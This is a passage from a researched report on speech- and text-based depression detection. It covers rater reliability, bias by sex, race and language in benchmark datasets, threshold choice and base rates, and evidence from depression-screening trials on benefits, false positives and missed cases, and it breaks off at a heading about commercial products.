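Kappa is 0 when clinicians agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For major depression it was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* calls "questionable". Agreement in the trials was higher for some other diagnoses. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, Florian Seemüller gives kappas of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder.

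Lin's disagreement figures convert roughly to kappa. At the cutoff of 10, acceptable raters agreed on about 60% of people. Chance agreement is lowest, at 50%, when each rater flags half of the people, so kappa was at most (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. After recalibration, two raters that each flag 30% would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of people. Their actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52.

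Lin's raters all worked from the same conversation, whereas the clinicians in the field trials asked their own questions on different occasions, and the patient's answers could change in between. Kappa also depends on how common the condition is in the sample. These results therefore do not show that recalibrated software is more reliable than clinicians.

Clinicians do better with identical material, at least when the case is clear. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries (*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, 2026). Two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, but 88% recognized the one case of depression. Most of the disagreement concerned schizophrenia and related disorders.

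*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of models with clinicians. An actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched one or more of the videos and marked 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. Ten models rated the transcripts, and the best two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched a panel of experts on 72% of items, compared with 68% for the average clinician.

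The models varied widely in how often they matched the experts. On the depression interview, with no symptom definitions in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts on 87% of items and GPT OSS 20B on 25%. Adding the definitions left Gemini at 87% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 84% to 68%. With only one interview per condition, these differences could be partly due to chance.

No clinicians rated the transcripts in Lin's study, so it can't show whether they would have agreed more than the models did. Even if clinicians and models disagree equally often, one clinician's unusually low threshold affects only that clinician's patients, while an offset in a screening product affects everyone it screens. The offset can also change unintentionally. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B with different software, using the same instructions on the same interviews, the typical rater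 changed its decision on 21% of participants.

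## Differences in error by sex, race and language

Some errors may mainly affect one group of people, unlike an offset, which shifts everyone's scores. Most research on this compares women and men in DAIC-WOZ. Fewer studies examine race or language, and the best-known result on race comes from Facebook posts, not interviews.

### Sex as a shortcut in DAIC-WOZ

In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 17 of 44 women (39%) have positive labels, compared with 14 of 63 men (22%). Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, were the first to point out that this imbalance could bias models. A model can raise its score by recognising women's voices and predicting "depressed" more often for them, without detecting anything about their mood.

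To measure the effect, they rebuilt DepAudioNet, a sound-only system from the 2016 competition, and trained it twice. The second time, they used 14 people from each of four groups (women and men, with and without positive labels) so that sex did not predict the label. Macro-F1 on the development group fell from 0.627 to 0.539. Having less data can't explain much of this fall. The original method already removed people with negative labels until the two classes were equal, so the training group shrank only from about 62 people to 56. Most of the loss was among depressed women, whose F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.40. For depressed men, F1 was below 0.30 both times.

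Versions of the system that worked from the raw sound wave changed much less, by −5% to +3%, and Bailey and Plumbley suggest that raw sound is more robust to the bias. The development group is too small to establish that, with seven depressed women and five depressed men. Correctly identifying one more depressed man raises the sensitivity for men by 20 percentage points.

### What later tests found

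Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, looked for the shortcut in the voice measurements. Of the 20 measurements that best separated people with positive and negative labels, 11 also differed between women and men, and four of the top five described pitch. But a model given all 88 measurements performed close to chance for both sexes and flagged only one woman and one man out of 107 people. Results were more accurate for men with 20 or 60 measurements, and for women with 30 or 88. Because the direction of this gap depended on the number of measurements, it is a poor guide to how another system will behave.

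Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, gave two voice models the speaker's gender as an extra input. On the official test group, the first model flagged women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men, which corresponds to 11 of the 24 women and 4 of the 23 men, although seven people of each sex were labelled depressed.

They then compared three corrections. One drops participants from the training data until the four groups are the same size. Another creates artificial participants by mixing the voice descriptions of two real people from the same group. The third, their own, also trains a small network on gender alone and, when assessing someone, subtracts that network's score from the full score.

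| Correction | First model: F1 | First model: women's flag rate ÷ men's | Second model: F1 | Second model: women's flag rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 2.64 | 0.78 | 1.92 |
| Equal groups | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Artificial people | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Subtracting the effect of gender | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The method that Hu and colleagues consider the best balance overshoots equality. Its ratio of 0.72 means that the model flags men 1.39 times as often as women, which is about as far from equality as the 1.37 from artificial people. In each case, the corrected model classified one more person out of 47 correctly than the uncorrected model did.

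On E-DAIC, a speech-based model made fewer errors for men than for women. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 15 voice measurements and reached 82% accuracy. They divided its error rate for each sex by the error rate of always giving the more common answer, so 0 means no errors and 1 means no improvement on that baseline. The result was 0.40 for men and 0.64 for women. The test group had 30 men and 24 women, so the network was wrong about roughly three men and six women. They warn that groups this small can produce apparent bias by chance.

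Text models can also be less accurate for one sex. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini one labelled DAIC-WOZ interview as an example and asked it to classify the others. Sensitivity was 0.74 for men and 0.81 for women, but only 38% of the men it flagged as depressed were labelled depressed, compared with 67% of the women. Their fairness score, 0.93 out of 1, does not reflect most of this difference because it compares only sensitivity. The balanced accuracy they report implies that the model wrongly flagged about 36% of men and 23% of women with negative labels. Telling the model to treat everyone equally raised the fairness score to 0.97, but the share of flagged men who were labelled depressed stayed at 38%.

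Two details weaken the result. The significance tests compare 20 repeated runs on the same people, so they show that the gap would reappear if someone reran the model, but not that it would reappear with new people. The labels also look wrong. Junias and colleagues count 42 positives among 186 participants, while Hu and colleagues' figures give 57 among 189. The difference is consistent with treating the 14 positives in the official test group as negatives, which would turn some correct flags into false alarms.

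### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a system finds five of the seven depressed women in the DAIC-WOZ test group. Its true sensitivity for women could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%. Even the full set of 189 participants includes only 31 women and 26 men with positive labels. With samples of that size, a study could reliably detect only a gap in sensitivity of about 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference between 75% and 65% would require about 330 depressed people in each group.

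The DAIC studies are good evidence that a model can use sex as a shortcut. They can't establish which sex a given system serves worse, or by how much, and their results point in both directions. (Lin's language-model raters did not even agree on whether men or women had the higher scores.)

Unequal sample sizes can look like a difference between the sexes, as in an analysis of the Italian ANDROIDS recordings. Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli (2026), in *Depression Markers in Speech*, estimated the positions of the lips and tongue from the sound and calculated how predictable, complex and repetitive their movements were. Of 54 comparisons between patients and healthy speakers, 45 were statistically significant in women and 10 in men. But the recordings include at least 80 women and only 32 men. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 32 randomly chosen women, 3 of the 54 comparisons were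 significant.

The significant effects in men were also larger than most of those in women. This is expected too, because only large effects reach significance in a small sample. The study does not establish whether depression changes women's speech more than men's.

### Race and the language of depression

The main evidence on race comes from social media. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender (Science News, *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*). White participants with more severe depression used more "I" words and wrote more about self-criticism and worthlessness, but Black participants' posts showed neither pattern (NIH Intramural Research Program, *Mining social media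 to learn how race influences depression descriptions*, 2024). Models that predicted depression from posts worked fairly well for White users and poorly for Black users, even when the researchers trained them only on Black users.

That last finding matters most for developers because it suggests that adding more Black users to the training data would not have been enough. The models apparently had little to learn from, at least in what people chose to post.

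However, De Freitas (2024) argues in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that Black users in particular may discuss mental illness only in private, because it can attract prejudice as well as stigma. De Freitas also notes that posts offer little context, and that the study used BERT, which was trained on far less varied text than current models. Interviewees are asked about their mood directly and in private, so the Facebook result may not apply to interviews.

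DAIC-WOZ can hardly show whether error differs by race or ethnicity, because Junias and colleagues count only nine African American and three Hispanic participants with positive labels. In their test, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for White participants, the reverse of the pattern in the Facebook data.

A language network trained on the transcripts flagged none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. Adding a penalty for unequal training errors between groups raised sensitivity to between 0.98 and 1.00 for all three groups and brought the fairness score close to 1, but the network achieved this by flagging about 85% of the people with negative labels. Another method, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the worst results, was less extreme, but only 24% of its flags on Hispanic participants were correct.

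### Language

Many systems fail when developers move them to another language, and the signs of depression can also differ between languages. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared English, Italian and Russian speakers. On one verbal measure, healthy English speakers averaged 157 and depressed ones 131, while the Russian averages were almost equal, at 111 and 108. "I" words were of little use in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, probably in part because Chinese writers, like Korean speakers, often leave the pronoun out. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with symptoms did use more "I" words when recalling bad memories, so the task may matter as much as the language.

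Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, gave the same task to people with a history of depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants spoke briefly about something they were looking forward to, averaging only about 30 words, and filled in the PHQ-8. The researchers trained classifiers on top of seven language models, using 208 recordings each time. Balancing the data by gender made no significant difference to any model. Changing the language made a significant difference to between one and six of the seven, and results were generally best in English. Each test used only about 31 recordings, so the rankings of individual models are unreliable.

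### A label that differs between groups

All of these comparisons treat the questionnaire as correct for everyone. A PHQ item works the same way in two groups if people with equally severe depression give the same answer on average in both. In the formula that SIGMA uses, the item would then have the same *a* and *b* values in both groups.

Equally depressed people from different groups can answer some PHQ-9 items differently. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* compared 1,670 Germans without a migration background with 307 Turkish immigrants and found that the items on sleep, appetite and loss of interest worked differently by language or ethnicity. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* cites an earlier Dutch study in which the item on slowed or restless movement worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch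 men.

In the German and Turkish comparison, the differences had no notable effect on total scores. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* found that the items worked similarly across sex, age and education groups in Peru, and it cites similar findings for age and sex among 90,846 people in Brazil.

These tests compare each item with the others, so they cannot detect a bias that affects all items equally. If men understated all eight symptoms to the same degree, they would simply appear less depressed. Only diagnostic interviews could reveal the error, as they did in the South African clinics where a PHQ-9 threshold of 10 missed more than half of the depressed patients.

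A system trained on such a label can appear fair on a benchmark while missing a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. Suppose that the questionnaire detects 85% of depressed women but only 60% of depressed men, and that a system reproduces the questionnaire's result with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 for both sexes. If the system's errors are independent of the questionnaire's, the system detects 71% of depressed women, as calculated earlier, but only 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56% of depressed men. A benchmark with only PHQ-8 labels would not show this gap, because it measures only agreement with the questionnaire.

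Yang and colleagues describe a case from general medicine in which commercial algorithms that recommended patients for preventive care gave White patients higher risk scores than African American patients. The algorithms had learned to predict health costs, and the bias shrank when researchers replaced costs with the number of active chronic conditions.

### Unequal base rates

Even when labels are correct and error rates are equal, a flag can mean different things in different groups. If a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.71 in two groups, and depression is twice as common in one as in the other, a flag is more likely to be correct in the group where depression is more common.

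| | 12% depressed | 6% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 120 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 85 | 43 |
| Wrongly flagged | 255 | 273 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 13.5% |

About one in four flags is correct in the first group and about one in seven in the second. The real difference between the sexes is probably smaller. Altalhi and colleagues cite World Health Organization estimates that 6.9% of women and 4.6% of men have depression. At those rates, about 15% of the flags on women and 11% of those on men would be correct.

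A separate threshold for each group can change this. To raise the second group's positive predictive value to 25%, a clinic would have to flag only people with much higher scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without depression, sensitivity in that group would fall from 71% to about 35%. With an imperfect test and unequal base rates, the clinic can equalise either sensitivity or positive predictive value across the groups, but not both.

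Separate thresholds also require labelled people from each group, and seven positive cases are far too few to set one. A separate threshold can correct scores that are too high or too low across a group, but it cannot fix a poor ranking of people within that group, such as the one the Facebook models produced for Black users.

Rebalancing the training data works earlier, by making sex or race useless for predicting the label. It usually discards data the model needed and teaches the model an artificial base rate. With equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed women and men, half of each sex in the training data is depressed, so the developer still has to reset the threshold for the people the system will screen. If the questionnaire misses more depressed men than women, rebalancing leaves that error in the labels.

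## Screening trials and the cost of wrong results

The harm that a given error rate does depends on how common depression is among the people a clinic screens, and on what happens after a flag. Among 1,000 people, the earlier example of a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.71 against a diagnostic interview would produce these results:

| Share with major depression | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
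|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 14 | 276 | 11% |
| 10% | 71 | 29 | 261 | 21% |
| 30% | 213 | 87 | 203 | 51% |

The first row is close to the general population, and the second to the patients in the questionnaire studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled. The third might describe a service for people already seeking help. At 5% prevalence, there are nearly eight false alarms for every case found. At 30%, half the flags are correct, but the system misses six times as many people.

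A negative result also does not rule out depression. At 10% prevalence, the system clears 668 people, 29 of whom have major depression. A cleared person's chance of having it has fallen from 10% to about 4%, which is still too high to ignore symptoms that the person or a doctor has noticed.

The questionnaire itself would find 85 of the 100 depressed people, miss 15 and wrongly flag 135 others. In the general population, 10% to 32% of positive PHQ results are correct, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), a survey of recent evidence.

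### Choosing the threshold

A clinic can move the system's threshold to reduce missed cases, which increases false alarms, or to do the reverse. If scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without depression, the same system could also operate at any of these settings. The counts are for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms |
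|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 90 | 10 | 512 |
| 0.85 | 0.53 | 85 | 15 | 425 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 71 | 29 | 261 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 50 | 50 | 121 |
| 0.43 | 0.90 | 43 | 57 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the one above it finds 14 more people with depression and adds 164 false alarms, about 12 for each extra case. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each mistake is. If a clinic considers a missed case *k* times as bad as a false alarm, it does least harm by flagging everyone whose probability of depression is at least 1 / (1 + *k*), which is 10% when *k* = 9.

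Researchers often skip this step and choose the threshold with the highest Youden's J. That score is equally common among people with and without depression, so a person who gets it has the same probability of depression as the population as a whole. Choosing it therefore amounts to treating a missed case as 9 times as bad as a false alarm at 10% prevalence, 19 times as bad at 5%, and a little over twice as bad at 30%. When a developer ships one fixed threshold, the value judgment it implies changes with each clinic's prevalence, though nobody decided on it.

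The people who run the clinic are better placed to choose the threshold, ideally with patients, because they know how many assessments they can do and what a flag leads to. If a false alarm means two more minutes with a form, a low threshold makes sense. According to the USPSTF, the PHQ-2, which consists of the first two PHQ questions, has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.67 at a threshold of 2. Among the same 1,000 people, it would find six more cases than the PHQ-9 and raise 162 more false alarms. That is reasonable if a flag leads to the remaining seven questions, but not if every flag leads to a clinical assessment.

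### Telling patients about a positive result

Accurate results help patients only if somebody acts on them. GET.FEEDBACK.GP, a trial in 64 German general practices, tested whether telling doctors and patients about a positive screen makes action more likely. *Depressionsscreening in der Hausarztpraxis* (Löwe, Braunschneider and Kohlmann, 2024) describes the trial's design and results.

In the waiting room, 8,129 patients completed the PHQ-9 on a device, and 1,030 (12.7%) scored 10 or more and qualified for the trial, which excluded anyone diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of about 340. In one group, nobody received the result. In another, the doctor received it before the appointment, with advice on further assessment and a reminder that a questionnaire can't establish a diagnosis. In the third, the patient also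 received a written result, information about depression and its treatment, and a recommendation to discuss the result with the doctor.

| | No feedback | Doctor only | Doctor and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score after six months | 4.15 | 4.19 | 4.91 |
| Depression on interview after six months | 34% | 34% | 29% |
| Doctor raised the subject of depression | 27% | 44% | 56% |
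| Patient received an offer of psychotherapy | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| Patient worried about depression after the questionnaire | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| Patient believed they were depressed | 32% | 42% | 46% |

The differences in depression scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Scores improved by about 0.8 points more with feedback to both doctor and patient than with no feedback, with a plausible range from 1.6 points better to slightly worse. A secondary analysis comparing that group with the other two combined found a difference that was just significant (p = 0.042). Feedback clearly changed the conversation in the consulting room, but not how many patients saw a psychiatrist or psychotherapist.

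Scores fell by more than four points even among patients whose result nobody saw. People tend to fill in a questionnaire on a worse day than usual, and many depressive episodes ease without treatment. Falling scores among users a company's system has flagged are therefore not evidence of benefit unless the company also followed similar people it had not flagged.

Only 35% to 40% of these patients had depression according to a diagnostic interview a month after the positive screen. Some of the others may have recovered by then, so they were not necessarily all false positives. Even the control patients answered nine questions about their mood minutes before seeing a doctor, so the trial had no unscreened group. It can therefore measure only the effect of passing on the result, rather than the effect of screening.

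Researchers also looked for groups of patients who benefited more, and found some benefit among women, people with a history of depression and people without an addiction. They tested 16 characteristics and reported any with a p-value below 0.10, so one or two would be expected by chance.

Löwe and colleagues estimated an 80% probability that feedback to the doctor alone was cost-effective compared with no feedback. In *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*, Kreis, König and colleagues (2026) applied different statistical models to the same trial and estimated 22% to 24%. For feedback to both doctor and patient, they estimated 28% to 44%. Patients whose doctors received the result used slightly more psychotherapy (fewer than two extra sessions on average), but their quality of life over the year was no better. Among patients whose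 depression was confirmed by interview a month after screening, the probability that feedback to both was cost-effective was 86% to 97%. Kreis and colleagues added that analysis after the trial, so it only suggests that feedback might be cost-effective if a diagnostic interview came first.

### An automated message without a doctor

The DISCOVER trial is closer to what an app would do. In *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening*, Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024) screened 4,878 people online in Germany. They randomly assigned the 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had no current diagnosis to no feedback, a standard message or a tailored one. Both messages gave the result, explained depression and recommended seeing a professional. The tailored message also referred to the person's symptoms, health insurance and place of residence.

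After six months, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with the standard message and 3.7 with the tailored one (p = 0.72). The groups did not differ in how many people sought help or started treatment. Almost everyone who received a message opened it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Most participants (87%) already thought they were or might be depressed.

*Patient involvement in developing a patient-targeted feedback intervention after depression screening* describes DEPSCREEN-INFO, an earlier trial in a single cardiology clinic that had a better result. Giving written feedback to heart patients as well as their cardiologists slightly reduced depression after six months. Löwe and colleagues point out that the trial did not exclude people with known depression and had no group without feedback. Neither of the larger trials reproduced the effect, though heart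 patients may also respond differently.

### Screening compared with no screening

The most direct test of whether screening helps is to compare people offered it with people not offered it. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence survey found three such studies published since August 2019 with at least a year of follow-up.

The most relevant trial is CODIACS-QoL, an American study that used the PHQ-8 with the usual cutoff of 10. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients with a past heart attack or unstable angina and no history of depression to one of three groups. The first received screening, a notice to the doctor and an organized treatment program, the second received only screening and the notice, and the third received neither. Eighteen months later, the groups' average PHQ-8 scores were 3.63, 3.60 and 3.69. The groups had also had similar numbers of depression-free days and lost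 the same amount of quality-adjusted life.

This result is weaker evidence against screening than it looks, because most patients weren't depressed and had nothing to gain. If one in ten screened positive and treatment lowered their scores by 3 points, a worthwhile improvement, the average for the whole group would fall by only 0.3 points. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.5 points, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit to the few who needed treatment.

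A study in Taiwan was large enough to detect small effects. It compared nearly five million adults aged 40 and over, who had a health check that included two questions about depression, with the same number who had not had one. The screened group was 63% more likely to start treatment for depression and 7% less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital. Suicide rates were similar overall, though higher among screened people over 65. However, the study did not assign people at random, and those who attend health checks differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment may not remove. The rest of the health check could also have affected these outcomes.

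The third study, in 12 Dutch hospitals, offered stroke patients an appointment with a specialist nurse that included emotional screening. One of several quality-of-life measures improved slightly, but depression scores did not differ significantly.

### False positives: measured harms

*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025) looked for harm among the DISCOVER participants. Trained students interviewed 820 of them by telephone a few days after the questionnaire, and 306 (37%) did not meet the criteria for major depression. Six months later, the researchers counted how many of these 306 had been diagnosed with depression or burnout, or had started a recommended treatment, and checked all participants for worsening symptoms.

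| | Standard message | Tailored message | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without meeting the criteria | 13 of 263 | 11 of 267 | 11 of 290 |
| Treatment without meeting the criteria | 19 of 263 | 21 of 267 | 24 of 290 |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts after one month | 37 of 300 | 24 of 297 | 20 of 312 |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts after six months | 31 of 296 | 39 of 297 | 29 of 309 |

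The denominators in the first two rows include people who had depression. Among the 306 people without depression, about 11% received a diagnosis and 21% started treatment within six months. The rates were similar without feedback, so the message did not cause most of this, and some people may have needed treatment for another condition, such as anxiety. But the trial was too small to rule out harm, because the risk of a wrong diagnosis after the standard message could plausibly have been 0.6 to 2.9 times the risk without feedback.

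After one month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who received the standard message and 6.4% of those who received none. This difference is worrying but could be due to chance, because the study made 16 comparisons with the no-feedback group, the difference had disappeared after six months, and the tailored message had no significant effect. In GET.FEEDBACK.GP, where patients saw a doctor immediately afterwards, suicidal thoughts did not increase. Until a trial designed to test for this harm settles the question, sending people a positive result through an app with no human follow-up is a risk that researchers have not explained.

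The effect of telling people they may be depressed is also partly known. In GET.FEEDBACK.GP, more patients worried and more believed they were depressed when they received their result. They were recalling their feelings a year later, though, and the belief may be accurate and useful for a person with depression. The online trial found no lasting difference in how concerned or upset people were about their symptoms, but in interviews for other studies, some people said an online result had shocked or discouraged them.

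Evidence on the risks of unneeded drug treatment comes from trials of antidepressants, not of screening. The USPSTF reports suicide attempts in 0.7% of adults taking newer antidepressants and 0.3% of those taking a placebo. Serious side effects overall were also more common with the most widely used class, though still rare. A false positive exposes a person to these risks only if a doctor then prescribes an antidepressant.

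### False positives: plausible harms

Trials have not measured stigma after a false positive, or what happens when the result reaches an employer or insurer. They also provide little evidence on the time that assessments take from other patients. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) treats this lost time as a central concern because Canadians already struggle to get mental health care. Using a prevalence of 11%, it calculates that screening 100 people with the PHQ-9 would find nine with depression, miss two and wrongly flag 13.

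One external reviewer told the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) that the great majority of these people would never go on to a psychiatric assessment. If so, most of the burden falls on family doctors. For the speech system at 10% prevalence, 261 false alarms at half an hour each would take them about 130 hours, compared with 36 hours for the 71 correct flags. Kreis and colleagues used a standard price for each visit, so their cost estimates would not reflect longer appointments.

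Overdiagnosis is harder to detect than a false positive, because the diagnosis is technically correct but the person would have recovered without it. The UK National Screening Committee cites research in which only 10% to 12% of people with milder symptoms went on to develop a more severe disorder. It also cites a study of more than 60,000 screened people, 7% of whom had raised symptoms or suicidal thoughts. Within eight weeks, 70% of that group had received an antidepressant, a referral or follow-up care, but the figures don't show how many of them needed it.

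### Missed cases and suicide risk

The German trials randomly assigned only people who had screened positive, so they can't show whether a negative result falsely reassures people. That harm is plausible, and its size depends on whether the system adds to a doctor's judgment or replaces it. The speech system misses 29 of every 100 depressed patients. If doctors kept recognizing about half of their depressed patients, as they do without screening, they would identify about 14 of those 29, and doctor and system together would find about 85 of every 100. If doctors stopped asking about depression once the system had given a negative result, those 14 people would lose the help they would have had without the system.

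A false negative can delay treatment, and untreated depression can damage work and relationships and is associated with heart disease and earlier death. But the studies behind these associations did not test delays caused by a negative screen.

The PHQ-8 has no question about suicide risk, which is a more serious gap for systems trained on it. Of the 948 DISCOVER participants in the harms analysis, 48% reported thoughts of death or self-harm on at least several days in the previous two weeks, and 16% on more than half the days. The website showed the 16% an urgent message with emergency contacts because of their answers to the ninth PHQ-9 question, which the PHQ-8 omits.

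The USPSTF reports that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care doctor in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis recorded in the month before their death. Adding a suicide question would not be enough to close this gap. The panel considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk. It also describes a trial of 18,882 people whose answers to the ninth question of the PHQ-9 indicated a raised risk. Those offered a brief online course in coping skills had a 29% higher rate of suicide attempts than those who received usual care. Developers can't assume that sending flagged users to a self-help program is harmless. A tool that records people talking freely also needs a person ready to respond when someone mentions suicide, whatever their score.

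### Why national bodies disagree

The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, with moderate certainty that it has a moderate net benefit. Canada's task force recommended against it in October 2025, grading its advice a "strong recommendation, very low-certainty evidence". The UK National Screening Committee's *Depression* page also states that screening "is not recommended". The committee's reasons, which date from 2020, are that the test would wrongly identify many people as depressed, that screening may not reduce the harm depression does, and that it was unclear whether treating mild depression prevents severe depression or how well the health service was managing existing cases.

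The 2026 evidence survey found too little new research to reconsider screening adults for depression. In *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026), the UK National Screening Committee asked for comments by August 3, 2026 on a proposal to stop reviewing the topic until important new evidence appears.

Much of the disagreement is about which trials count. The USPSTF relied on 17 trials with 18,437 participants, in which screening programs reduced the odds of having depression about six months later by 40%. Only four had an unscreened control group. The others screened everyone and gave the results only to the intervention group's clinicians. Most programs also included extra care, such as a manager who followed up with patients, and the benefit may come mainly from that care. The average difference in symptom severity was one point, and the range included no difference.

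The Canadian task force gave most weight to trials that compared screening with no screening. One showed little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and two had very uncertain results. The task force found no trials that measured harm directly. It still made a strong recommendation against screening because it opposes spending scarce resources on something without a demonstrated benefit. The USPSTF does not consider the cost of providing a service.

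The Canadian, UK and American screening bodies also differ in their general approach to questionnaire screening. *Consistency and sources of divergence in recommendations on screening with questionnaires* compared their advice on all conditions as of 2016. The Canadian and UK bodies recommended against questionnaire screening in all 11 of their recommendations. The American panel recommended it in four and found the evidence insufficient in seven, but never recommended against it.

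The positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Under all of them, doctors should assess patients who have symptoms, and the Canadian advice does not cover people with a history of mental illness or a suspected diagnosis. The American recommendation depends on clinics being able to confirm the diagnosis and treat it. The evidence supports screening as part of a program with staff to follow up, but gives little support to handing out questionnaires alone.

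### What the trials imply for speech and text systems

None of the evaluations of speech and text systems, including SIGMA and Tieleman and colleagues' chatbot model, randomly assigned patients and compared their later health. Such a trial may exist, but until one is identified, the case that these systems help patients rests on the questionnaire trials. The USPSTF's evidence on accuracy is also about questionnaires, so its recommendation doesn't extend to software that estimates questionnaire scores.

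The trials suggest that detection is not the main obstacle. In GET.FEEDBACK.GP, doctors and patients received the result of a well-tested questionnaire, and the share of patients offered psychotherapy rose by nine percentage points. If a speech system's flags had the same effect at 10% prevalence, about 30 more people per 1,000 would receive an offer. If doctors made these offers without regard to whether patients had depression, only six of the 30 would have it. Doctors would presumably do better, but they would first have to spend time checking which flags were correct.

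Proving a benefit would also take a much larger trial than the German ones. Suppose a message improves depression by 0.25 standard deviations, the effect GET.FEEDBACK.GP was designed to detect, but only in people who are depressed. With 21% of flags correct, the average effect among everyone flagged would be about 0.05 standard deviations. A two-group trial would need about 5,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

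A speech system could still be useful if it reached people whom questionnaires don't. That depends on where a clinic uses it. The table compares three arrangements for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, under the same assumptions, which give the system a sensitivity and specificity of 0.71.

| Arrangement | Questionnaires | Clinical assessments | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
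| Everyone fills in the PHQ-9 | 1,000 | 220 | 85 | 15 |
| The system alone decides who is assessed | 0 | 332 | 71 | 29 |
| A flag prompts a questionnaire, and a positive screen leads to assessment | 332 | 176 | 68 | 32 |

Using the system alone to decide who gets assessed is the worst option wherever people are willing to fill in a questionnaire. It sends more people to assessment than the questionnaire does and finds fewer of those with depression. Access to help would also depend on a score that can shift when the model or microphone changes.

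Using a flag to prompt a questionnaire limits the harm from false alarms, because most take only a few minutes of the patient's time. Compared with giving everyone the questionnaire, this saves 668 questionnaires but misses 17 people whom the questionnaire would have found. That could be sensible for an insurer's telephone line that already records its calls, but not for a clinic with a waiting room. These figures assume that the system adds no information to the questionnaire. If it detected signs that the questionnaire misses, and the two made unrelated errors, the prompt would lead to about 99 assessments, 60 of which would find depression. A clinic using this arrangement should not change the care of people the system clears, or tell them they are well.

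Monitoring patients already in care avoids some of these problems. They know their diagnosis, a clinician is already responsible for them, and depression is common enough among them that a flag is much more likely to be right. The screening trials and the Canadian recommendation don't apply to them. But monitoring needs a system that measures change within one person, which most of the benchmarks can't test. SIGMA's typical error is 4.13 points, so if its errors at two interviews were unrelated, any change of less than about 11 points would be uncertain. If it overestimated the same person by the same amount each time, the errors would cancel and it could detect much smaller changes. Only repeated interviews with the same patients could show which case is closer to the truth. Until then, a monthly PHQ-9 is easier to interpret, and it includes the question about suicidal thoughts. A clinic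 that wants to try speech monitoring could use a worsening score as a reason to call a patient sooner, but shouldn't cancel an appointment because a score has improved.

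## Products on sale, uses outside the clinic and the law

Several companies already sell software that scores mood or mental health from speech, and they offer it to clinics, insurers and employers. Few have published tests of their software, and company staff took part in most of the published tests. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) describes voice analysis as "not yet ready for use in practice".

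### Kintsugi's voice tool

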